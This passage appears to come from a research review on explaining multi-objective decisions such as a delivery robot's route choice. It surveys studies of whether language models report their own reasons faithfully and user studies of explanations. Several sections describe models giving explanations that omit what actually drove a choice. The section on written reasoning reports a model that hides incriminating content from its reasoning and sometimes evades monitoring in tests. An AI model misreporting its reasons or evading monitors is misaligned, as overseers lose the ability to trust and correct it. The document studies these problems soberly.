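Route C has the highest total but leaves nobody more than 2.2 worse off. A group could reasonably choose it as a compromise, though the robot wouldn't choose it using either person's weight or the average of the two. Which route is right depends on whether the group cares more about the total or about the person who does worst, and the robot can't learn this by asking each person about minutes and disturbances.

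How the system combines people's answers also affects whether they answer honestly. Suppose three people have weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.57 and the robot takes route B. If the first person claims a weight of 0.9, the average rises to 0.63 and the robot takes route A, which she prefers. In a vote between the two routes, she would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the result would not reflect how strongly each person feels.

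*Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) addresses how several people can agree on one formula for a system that serves them all. Wohlrab and Garlan later built a tool in which people set priorities and firm limits, such as a minimum battery charge. The tool combines their inputs, points out conflicts, proposes ways to reach agreement and produces a formula the system can use. They tried it with 14 participants who thought aloud as they worked, to learn how people negotiate and whether they understood and liked the tool.

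To find each person's priorities, the method asks how many times more important one objective is than another. In Wohlrab's example, someone says that travel time is nine times as important as safety and seven times as important as privacy, and that safety and privacy are equally important. These answers don't quite fit together, since the first two imply that privacy matters somewhat more than safety. A standard calculation finds the weights that fit best: about 0.80 for travel time, 0.10 for privacy and 0.10 for safety. (The slide attaches the 0.80 to safety, which must be a slip.)

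People can easily say how important each objective is, but their answers are hard to interpret. If someone says that disturbance is three times as important as time, w is 0.25. With that weight, a robot that measures time in minutes would take route B, but one that measures it in seconds would take route A. The answer is useful only if the person knows the scale the robot uses for each objective. Asking the person to choose between A and B avoids this problem.

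### Preferences that change

A person may choose route B on Monday and route A on Friday. She may have made a mistake, her priorities may have changed, or she may have wanted something like route C all along. If she made a mistake, the robot should keep its belief roughly as it was. If her priorities have changed, it should give the older answer less influence. If no weight fits her preferences, it should ask for acceptable levels instead of weights. The two answers alone don't show which is the case, so the robot may need to ask what was different on Friday.

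Zintgraf and colleagues kept contradictory answers in the data and found that removing them made no significant difference. But their simulated users had fixed preferences, so the result doesn't show that old answers are harmless when people change their minds.

A system that has kept its objectives separate can adapt easily once it knows about the change. Vamplew and colleagues suggest working out in advance the best policies for all the ways people might value the objectives, choosing one, and having a person review the results. If only her priorities have changed, the system switches to another policy without retraining. If its estimates were wrong, it has to learn more. If she cares about something missing from the objectives, an engineer has to change the system.

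### Explanations that shape the answer

Since people need an explanation before they can answer, the robot can influence what they say, even if everything it tells them is true. "Would you like to save four minutes?" and "Would you like to spare six people?" are questions about the same two routes. If the robot offers only A and B, it will never find out that someone would have preferred C. When R-XIMO identifies only one competing objective, the user may not consider relaxing any other. The forestry expert praised R-XIMO's suggestions for showing him where to focus.

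Misitano and colleagues hope that suggestions will have the opposite effect and help people move away from a first solution they might otherwise stay attached to, but they say their work does not allow definite claims about this. A designer can reduce the risk by showing all the Pareto-optimal options when there are only a few, giving the figures for every objective, and varying the order. Asking people before revealing which route the robot prefers would also help.

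The robot should also record which routes the person saw when she answered. Someone who thinks a minute is worth 1.7 disturbances would approve of B if she saw it only beside C, although A suits her better. Her approval shows only that her weight is below 0.67. If the robot assumes she prefers B to every other route, it will wrongly conclude that her weight is below 0.6, keep taking B, and have no reason to ask her again.

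## Whether language models can report their own reasons

If a planner controls the delivery robot, the weight w is a number in a file, and the program that writes the explanation can look it up. If a language model chooses the route instead, no file contains such a weight. The model receives the four rows of the route table and a note about the parcel, and it outputs "route B". When the person waiting asks why the robot didn't take route A, the model generates more text, perhaps "I wanted to spare the people in the corridor." It may generate this answer because it learned to write from text by many people, and most sensible people who chose route B would say the same. The answer may also describe what led to the choice, but nothing in how the model generates text guarantees that it does.

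Many models now write out reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can help produce the answer because a model generates text piece by piece, and everything it has already written affects what it writes next. The answer may still depend on things the reasoning leaves out. An explanation requested after a decision can't have influenced that decision, and can at best draw on the same information.

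### Hidden weights

Most tests of self-explanation check whether a model mentions a particular influence. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) went further and asked models how much weight they gave each factor in a decision, which the person waiting for the parcel needs to know.

The researchers assigned 100 characters one kind of decision each. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed the options and the choice, but not the weights. The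 models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

Training does not instil weights perfectly, so the researchers also had to find out which weights the models were using. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

P(model picks the first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

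Here each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, and the b values are the weights that best fit the choices. As with people's answers about routes, each choice narrows down the possible weights, and the regression allows for some inconsistency. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

Finally, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the reports. They asked every question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

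| Reports compared with the weights inferred from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on these choices | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no training on these decisions, so their choices reflected what they already assumed about each character. Training on reports raised the correlation here too, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the researchers knew of for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

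These results are impressive for models that had never seen the weights, but the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the inferred weights at a correlation of .54, and about 55% at .74. Some of the unexplained variation may come from errors in the inferred weights, since 50 choices do not determine five weights exactly.

Even when the correlation across 500 weights is good, a small error can matter for one decision. If the robot acts on w = 0.55, which leads to route B, but reports 0.65, which leads to route A, the report is fairly close but would make the robot's choice look like a mistake.

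The experiment doesn't show that a model's explanations in ordinary use are accurate. Each decision involved five listed attributes, and the models had to give a number for each. In most conversations nobody lists the relevant considerations, and the model's preferences may not fit a weighted sum. The result for new characters comes closest to ordinary use, but those weights weren't random, so common sense could have helped the models guess them.

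### Stored facts

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models used introspection to produce their reports. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. It could then repeat that description without examining how it chooses.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, regard this as a general weakness of the evidence for introspection. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone, and that the model represent its internal states as internal states, not just use them. They compare this to computer programs, which all use values in memory, though only some can also describe those values.

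Singh and colleagues credit the hidden-weights experiment with strong controls against guessing from the input, and their own tests concern other experiments. In one, models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did just as well. In another, models had seemed to notice when researchers altered their internal activity, but Singh and colleagues found that four models often reported such an alteration when they had only been given an unusual prompt.

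A person waiting for a parcel may not care whether the robot introspects in this demanding sense. A planner that looks up w doesn't, but its report is reliable because it uses the same number to choose the route. A language model's choices and reports may depend on different things. If so, further training could shift its choices from w = 0.5 to w = 0.7 while it kept reporting 0.5.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the model for a connection between its reports and the process that produced its behaviour. They call a report grounded if it arises from that process. A report can be accurate without being grounded if the model has learned a true description separately.

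The researchers first repeated the hidden-weights experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose according to the intended weights, which had correlations of about .9 with the weights inferred from their choices. Only the largest model began to report its new preferences accurately. Reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

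In a better-tuned version of the largest model, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices:

| Training checkpoint | Choices against intended weights | Reports against inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

A model can therefore follow a set of weights well but barely be able to state them. The .83 is probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the best one partly by how accurate the model's reports were.

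They then trained small add-ons to both versions, each on one new character, and measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions, on a score with a maximum of 1, was .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

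One possible explanation is that a model can report a preference only if training stores it in a layer early enough that the model's existing ability to describe things can draw on it. In another test that supports this, the 14-billion-parameter model reported its weights poorly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

This is the best evidence so far that some self-reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. Plunkett worked on both papers, so it isn't an independent replication. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score for one model would not show that its reports are ungrounded.

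### Reasons for ordinary recommendations

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models with no special training recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. The researchers randomly varied each hotel's features and position in the list, so differences in how often the models recommended a hotel show which of these influenced their choices.

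| Difference between hotels | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| Last in the list instead of first | −3.7 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |

Baig and colleagues then ranked the features by their influence and by how often the models' reasons mentioned them. The correlation between the two rankings was between .59 and .85, depending on the model, so the reasons were far from arbitrary. But hardly any reasons mentioned the hotel's place in the list, although coming first was worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. One model mentioned the brand in 55% of its reasons, though brand had very little influence across all the models.

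How often a model mentions a feature is only a rough substitute for a stated weight, because a model may reasonably mention only what set the winning hotel apart. Leaving out the effect of list order is harder to excuse, since a hotel's place in the list is no reason to prefer it. A delivery robot run by such a model might choose route B partly because it came first in the table, but explain the choice by citing the people in the corridor. A planner's choice would depend on row order only if it had to break a tie.

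A good explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

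(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such an advantage mixed, because models' judgments about grammar did not match their own probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities.

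Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't account for both choices, and the explanation left out whatever made the victims' sex matter.

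People can check some explanations more directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models were asked to edit an input so that their answer would change, and the researchers then tested whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. If the robot claims it would have taken route A if that route had disturbed only six people, an engineer can change the nine in the table to six and run the decision again.

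### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably influenced it and should appear in the written reasoning as a reason for the answer.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When rewards during training led models to use hints more, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

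Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer may miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a higher rate in a newer study may reflect the scoring method rather than progress.

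Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar problems with ordinary questions. Some models gave systematically biased answers and justified them without mentioning the bias. Models trained to reason at length generally did better but still had some of these problems.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for a robot that has to learn what people want, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as her political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. The information either stated the preference or left the model to infer it, and it appeared either in the user's message or in something the model received through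 a tool, such as her emails.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates but found the same pattern.

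If the recipient writes that she is in a hurry, a robot run by such a model will probably record this as its reason for taking route A. It is less likely to record the reason if it inferred her hurry from her calendar. She needs the explanation more in that case, because she never told the robot she was in a hurry and may want to correct the inference.

Newer models do not necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer reading its reasoning is less able to detect problems. Astra is better able to control what its reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

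OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The tests show that a company can't assume its next model's reasoning will be as easy to monitor as its last one's. But they concern misconduct, so they don't show that Astra misreports ordinary trade-offs. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend Astra's architecture until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

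### Training for accurate reports

Companies could train models to write reasoning that looks honest, but a model might then learn to hide things better. Plunkett and colleagues therefore suggest training self-reports separately, in the hope that the reasoning also improves.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with known answers. In one experiment, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether it changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small public model. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

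| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Fully correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

In Li and colleagues' data, about half the hints changed the model's answer, but before the model was trained to explain itself, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training greatly improved its predictions, and the model learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it. The trained model is a copy that explains the original, which Li and colleagues left unchanged. They warn that people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

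Other training aims to get models to admit wrongdoing. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models on examples of mistakes followed by honest admissions, so that they will also disclose hidden objectives when questioned. The objectives in its tests were written in the prompt, and the method works only if the model can put its objective into words. In OpenAI's related "confessions" method, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions.

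A language model's report of its own reasons can leave out how it weighed competing objectives, as can tracing its behaviour back to requirements. A robot told to deliver parcels quickly without disturbing people unnecessarily could truthfully report that it had complied, whether it took route A or route B, without explaining why it chose that route.

Training also requires correct answers for the model to learn from. Li and colleagues got them by removing the hint and rerunning the model, and Plunkett and colleagues got them by choosing the weights themselves. When a model's preferences come from ordinary training, someone first has to work out what they are.

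### Reading a weight and inferring one

An engineer who doubts a planner's explanation can check it against the weight in the file. She can also find out whether the explaining program read an outdated copy of the file.

With a language model, she has to present many pairs of routes and infer the weight from the model's choices. This assumes that a weighted sum describes those choices, so a model that reliably chose route C would look inconsistent.

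The weight may also change with how the engineer presents the routes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often weighted identical investments differently when only their labels or positions changed. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), every model had some preference between "option A" and "option B" regardless of what the options contained. The engineer can average this out by varying the order, but the average may not describe the particular delivery someone is asking about.

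A designer can avoid much of this by having a planner choose the route and using the language model only for conversation, much as Fouilhé and colleagues did with conflicting goals. If the recipient writes that her parcel is urgent, the model might translate this into w = 0.7. Before setting off, the robot can tell her that it will take route A because it now counts a minute as more than two disturbances. She can see how the number affects the people in the corridor and change it if she disagrees, even though nobody may be able to say exactly how the model arrived at it.

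## Whether explanations help people judge a system

Suppose the delivery robot takes route B and tells the person waiting that route A would have saved four minutes but disturbed six more people. A researcher could measure whether the explanation helped by asking her if she found it useful, or by having her guess which route the robot will take tomorrow. The researcher could also find out how much she cares about each objective and check whether she can tell if route B was the right choice for her.

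An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. She may like it simply because it is short. If she concludes from it that the robot avoids crowded corridors, she will predict tomorrow's route correctly as long as the corridors look the same, but she may never notice that route A would suit her better. Or she may judge today's choice correctly from the two figures but be unable to predict what the robot will do in another building, because the explanation doesn't include how much weight the robot gives each objective.

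To keep control of a system, a user has to recognise the decisions she would not endorse. Being able to predict its decisions also helps, because she can then step in before it acts. Whether she likes the explanations matters less, though people may stop reading ones they dislike.

### Asking people what they think

In *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), 21 specialists in autonomous underwater vehicles watched three videos of missions. In each video, an operator typed a question, such as why a vehicle was spiralling up, and received an answer. Seven specialists saw answers that gave several possible reasons in detail, seven saw only the most likely reason in detail, and seven saw several reasons stated briefly. A brief reason might be that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The detailed version added that it did this at the start of a survey to improve the data.

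People who saw several brief reasons gave the highest ratings for how much the explanations had increased their understanding, averaging 5.86 out of 7, compared with 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for a single detailed one. Both differences from the brief version were statistically significant. But the study didn't test what participants understood, and it had no group without explanations. Participants had also rated their knowledge of such vehicles above 6 out of 7 before they began. The result is a useful hint about how specialists like explanations worded, but a brief explanation can easily make people feel that they understand more than a detailed one would.

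*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers it covered. It criticizes some of those studies for measuring whether people believed the explanations were useful without also measuring whether they were in fact useful and accurate.

### Describing and predicting a program

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested what 124 students at Oregon State University had learned about a program that plays a simple strategy game. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About half the students studied engineering, and 97 had played games of this type for at least ten hours.

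At each of 14 points in the game, the program had to attack one of four objects on a map. Participants predicted which one it would choose and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. Another saw a reward decomposition, a set of bars showing how many points the program expected from each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the program's estimates, and a fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

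The group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly better than the group that saw neither. Based on the published statistics, the explanations account for about 12% of the variation in scores between those two groups. Neither kind alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference, but accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

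The prediction results are less encouraging. Success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving as it saw more explanations, though differences in difficulty between the decisions could have hidden some learning. Still, participants could evidently explain the program well without getting steadily better at predicting its next move.

The bars also helped some people find a fault. The program had learned to predict heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. Eight participants pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars. Most people who saw the bars did not mention the fault, so a designer can't rely on one user to notice such a fault.

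Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE, which combines reward decomposition with a filter for interesting decisions, with 54 software engineers from universities and companies. They measured how well the engineers performed tasks with it and asked how useful and easy to use they found it. Engineers are the right people to test if the purpose is to debug a self-adaptive system, but their results would be little evidence of whether someone waiting for a parcel could understand the XRL-DINE dashboard.

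Another possible test is to ask people what a program's goal is, as in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). For the delivery robot, this might mean asking whether it gives more weight to saving time or to not disturbing people. Someone who could answer that would have much of what she needs to judge whether the robot's priorities match her own.

### Recognising an unsuitable plan

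Sukkerd and colleagues tested this last ability. They recruited 106 experienced crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, and excluded seven who failed comprehension checks. The other 99 received a list of prices to treat as their own priorities, such as one dollar for each second of travel. Each participant then saw three routes that a robot proposed to take through a building and judged whether each route was the best available at those prices. Across the study, half the proposed routes were the best. The researchers had computed the other half using different, randomly chosen priorities.

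All 99 participants saw the route on a map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also received contrastive explanations with up to three alternative routes.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper's discussion says so. The published coefficients imply these probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

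| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best | 68% | 89% |
| Another route was better | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people recognised fewer than half of the routes that did not suit their priorities, even though they knew exactly how long each route would take and how many collisions to expect. A user can't tell from these figures alone whether a better route was available. If the delivery robot reports that route B takes ten minutes and disturbs three people, she can't know whether that is good until she learns about route A.

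The group without explanations saw no alternative routes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from seeing other routes. A plain table of the delivery robot's four routes might have helped as much as a sentence about what was "not worth it". To find out, researchers would need a third group that sees the alternatives and their figures without an explanation of the robot's choice.

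The task was also easier than judging a real robot, because participants were given exact prices, while most people have no price in mind for disturbing a colleague. Participants could use a calculator and had passed a test on applying such prices. With explanations, they could add up the cost of each route and compare the totals.

Some of the remaining errors may have come from which alternatives people were shown. Someone who sees route B compared only with route C may approve of B even though route A would suit her better. The experiment did not examine how often this happened.

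### Finding a better plan

In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants could only approve or reject the robot's plan. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues let participants improve a plan in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). Participants picked goals, saw a plan that met them, and tried again for up to 30 minutes. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and those who scored more earned a larger bonus. Only one of the two groups could ask why a plan missed a goal and learn which other goals they would have to give up to meet it.

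The researchers used three planning problems and collected results from 50 crowd workers in each group for each problem. Many people took part in more than one.

| Problem | Conflicts between goals | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A family's afternoon | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Deliveries with limited fuel | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| A Mars rover | 102 | Not significant |

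People rated the explanations about equally helpful in all three problems, at around 6 out of 7, so the ratings alone would not have shown that the explanations helped less with the rover problem. The explanations' advantage in that problem was larger among people who had used the tool before, but still rarely significant. Experience may matter more when a problem has many conflicts, because each answer can then contain more information than a newcomer knows how to use.

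However, the researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but could not remove the equivalent people from the other group, where nobody could ask. If people who ask no questions also tend to make less effort, removing them left the explanation group more motivated than the other group, and some of its advantage may have come from this difference and not from the explanations. Counting everyone who was offered explanations, whether or not they used them, would have avoided this bias.

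Giving goals points also poorly suits the method's purpose. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledged this in a 2020 pilot with six planning researchers. They had designed the tool for people whose preferences may not fit a formula, but they needed a formula to score the results. If a formula were available in practice, a program could calculate the best plan without anyone searching by hand.

Fouilhé and colleagues later compared two ways of delivering the same kind of explanation. They gave 131 crowd workers a harder version of the family's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers in fixed wording. The other 66 could type questions to a language model or pick from its suggestions. Everyone had 15 minutes, and the highest possible score was 27 points.

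| | Fixed questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the highest score | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Questions per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans were hardly any better. This suggests that a more pleasant interface can raise people's opinion of an explanation without improving their decisions much. The group also asked fewer questions, but this was partly because one typed question could trigger several searches.

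Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher, with a correlation of .33. The other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help those who use them most. It could also mean that careful participants both asked more and planned better. The researchers would have to vary how many questions people are allowed to ask to distinguish between these explanations.

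The later study did not include a group without explanations because the 2022 study had already found explanations useful. But the 2022 study found no significant benefit in its hardest problem, and the later study had more than twice as many conflicts. The explanations may have helped both groups equally or helped neither.

Users who can ask a system to explain itself may still need help thinking of questions. People in a pilot for the study often struggled to do so, so the researchers added suggestions, and participants took 62% of their questions from those. The most popular type of question was whether more goals could fit into the plan. Whoever designs the suggestions therefore has considerable influence over what users learn.

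### When people accept wrong decisions

An explanation can make a system more persuasive without making it more reliable. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. People worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were on tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

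The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues suggests the opposite. Based on the probabilities above, participants without explanations approved 56% of the unsuitable routes, compared with 25% for those with explanations. There was no sign that explanations worked less well when the robot's priorities differed from the participant's.

The two studies differ in what people had to judge. Whether a review is positive does not depend on the reader's priorities, so someone who is unsure may reasonably defer to the system. But a user deciding whether four minutes are worth six disturbances has to apply her own priorities, which she may know better than the robot does. If the explanation shows her that the decision depends on this tradeoff, she has less reason to defer.

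In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they might gain by it. If checking an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, people will often accept the answer. In experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check.

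The delivery robot's explanation makes it easier for the user to check the decision against her own priorities, but not to check the facts behind it. Once she knows that route A would save four minutes and disturb six more people, she can judge in a few seconds whether the time saved is worth the disturbance. To check that there are nine people in corridor A, she would still have to go and look. If the robot's camera has counted coats as people, the explanation will be wrong but still clear and precise, and she will probably believe it. A recent picture of the corridor would protect against this mistake better than a longer explanation.

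In the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, the robots had the wrong priorities for some participants but never had false estimates. So the experiment tested only the kind of mistake that contrastive explanations make easy to find. If researchers repeated the experiment with some wrong headcounts, the explanations might well lead people to approve more bad routes.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is right. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants without explanations rated their confidence at about 2.8 on average, and explanations raised this by 0.42. Participants were wrong much more often when the robot's route did not suit them, yet their confidence was almost the same as when it did. Those who still approved an unsuitable route after reading an explanation may therefore have been more confident in it than they would have been without one.

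### Explanations that only sound right

A false explanation can pass a test that measures only whether people find it convincing. The underwater-vehicle study shows how this might happen. The researchers had an expert watch videos of missions and say aloud why the vehicles behaved as they did. They turned these comments into a tree of possible reasons, and their program produced explanations by comparing the tree with the vehicle's current status and history. The method works with any vehicle, whatever its control software, because the reasons come from the expert and not from the software.

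Experts are often right, but if the expert has misunderstood the vehicle, the explanations will contain the same mistake in language that other experts find natural. Participants might then report that they understand the vehicle better when they have only learned the expert's theory of it. The 2022 survey warns against substituting such rationalisations for explanations.

Saliency maps carry a related risk because people have to interpret them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain programs that play video games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They propose testing each interpretation by using it to predict how the program will respond to a change in the game, then making that change. They conclude that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing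 them.

Suppose a saliency map shows that the people in corridor A strongly affect the delivery robot's choice. A user might conclude that the robot is trying not to disturb them, but the map also fits a robot that has learned that crowds slow it down. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the people move to the side and leave the corridor clear. A robot that avoids disturbing people should still take route B, while one that only avoids delays should switch to route A. An engineer can test this in a simulation, but a passer-by looking at the map cannot.

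Researchers need both a test of whether an explanation is faithful and a user study of whether people understand it, because neither result establishes the other. They should test faithfulness first, since there is little point in finding the clearest wording for a reason that did not produce the decision.

### What each study counted as understanding

The studies differ so much in what they measured that their results can hardly be combined.

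| Study | Participants | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | 21 specialists in underwater vehicles | Saying that the explanations increased their understanding |
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 students without training in AI | Describing the program and predicting its moves |
| Metzger and colleagues | 54 software engineers | Performing tasks with the dashboard |
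| Sukkerd and colleagues | 99 crowd workers | Recognising whether a plan was the best for given priorities |
| Eifler and colleagues | 100 crowd workers for each of three problems | Finding a plan worth many points |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | 131 crowd workers | Finding a plan worth many points |

Beyer and colleagues found the same variety in their 2026 review of self-explaining systems. They know of no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and researchers choose whatever measure seems to suit their case. Some measures, such as completeness, readability or similarity to a reference text, need no participants. Many researchers prefer these because user studies take time and money, and because a program can calculate the scores while the system is still in development. In user studies, participants typically perform a task with and without explanations. Researchers then ask for their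 opinions or record something objective, such as how long they took.

When objectives compete, how quickly a user decides is a doubtful measure of whether an explanation helped. A user who immediately accepts route B finishes sooner than one who considers whether she would prefer route A, but the second user makes better use of the explanation.

The review also reports that nobody has tested whether self-explaining systems' explanations are robust. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same under small changes that don't affect the decision or the reasons for it. Suppose the delivery robot mentions an alternative only if it saves at least three minutes, and route A takes seven minutes today instead of six. The robot will say that it could have saved three minutes. If its estimate for route A then rises by six seconds, the saving falls below three minutes and the robot will not mention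 any faster route. It still takes route B for the same reason, but the user would get a different impression of her options.

Such a fault could also affect the results of user studies. A participant who saw the first explanation might correctly reject route B, while one who saw the second might approve it. The researchers could easily attribute their different answers to a difference between the two people.

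### The experiment that is missing

The 2017 requirement is for a system to both explain its decisions and ask for help, so a test should combine the two. A robot would explain its options to people, ask what they want, and act on their answers over many trips. Researchers would then score whether the robot made the trade-off each person wanted.

None of the studies above does this. Fouilhé and colleagues come closest, because their participants used explanations to search for a good compromise and the system didn't know how many points each goal was worth. But the system never asked participants about their priorities, which the study had assigned. The job-offer study by Zintgraf and colleagues also assigned priorities, and it tested ways of asking people about them but not explanations. The forestry expert who used R-XIMO had real preferences and received explanations, but he was the only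 participant.

A good experiment would need four groups: one with explanations and questions, one with only explanations, one with only questions, and one with neither. Otherwise, a better result could be due to the robot's questions alone, while the explanations only added reading time. The groups without explanations should still see the same options and figures, to avoid the uncertainty in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues.

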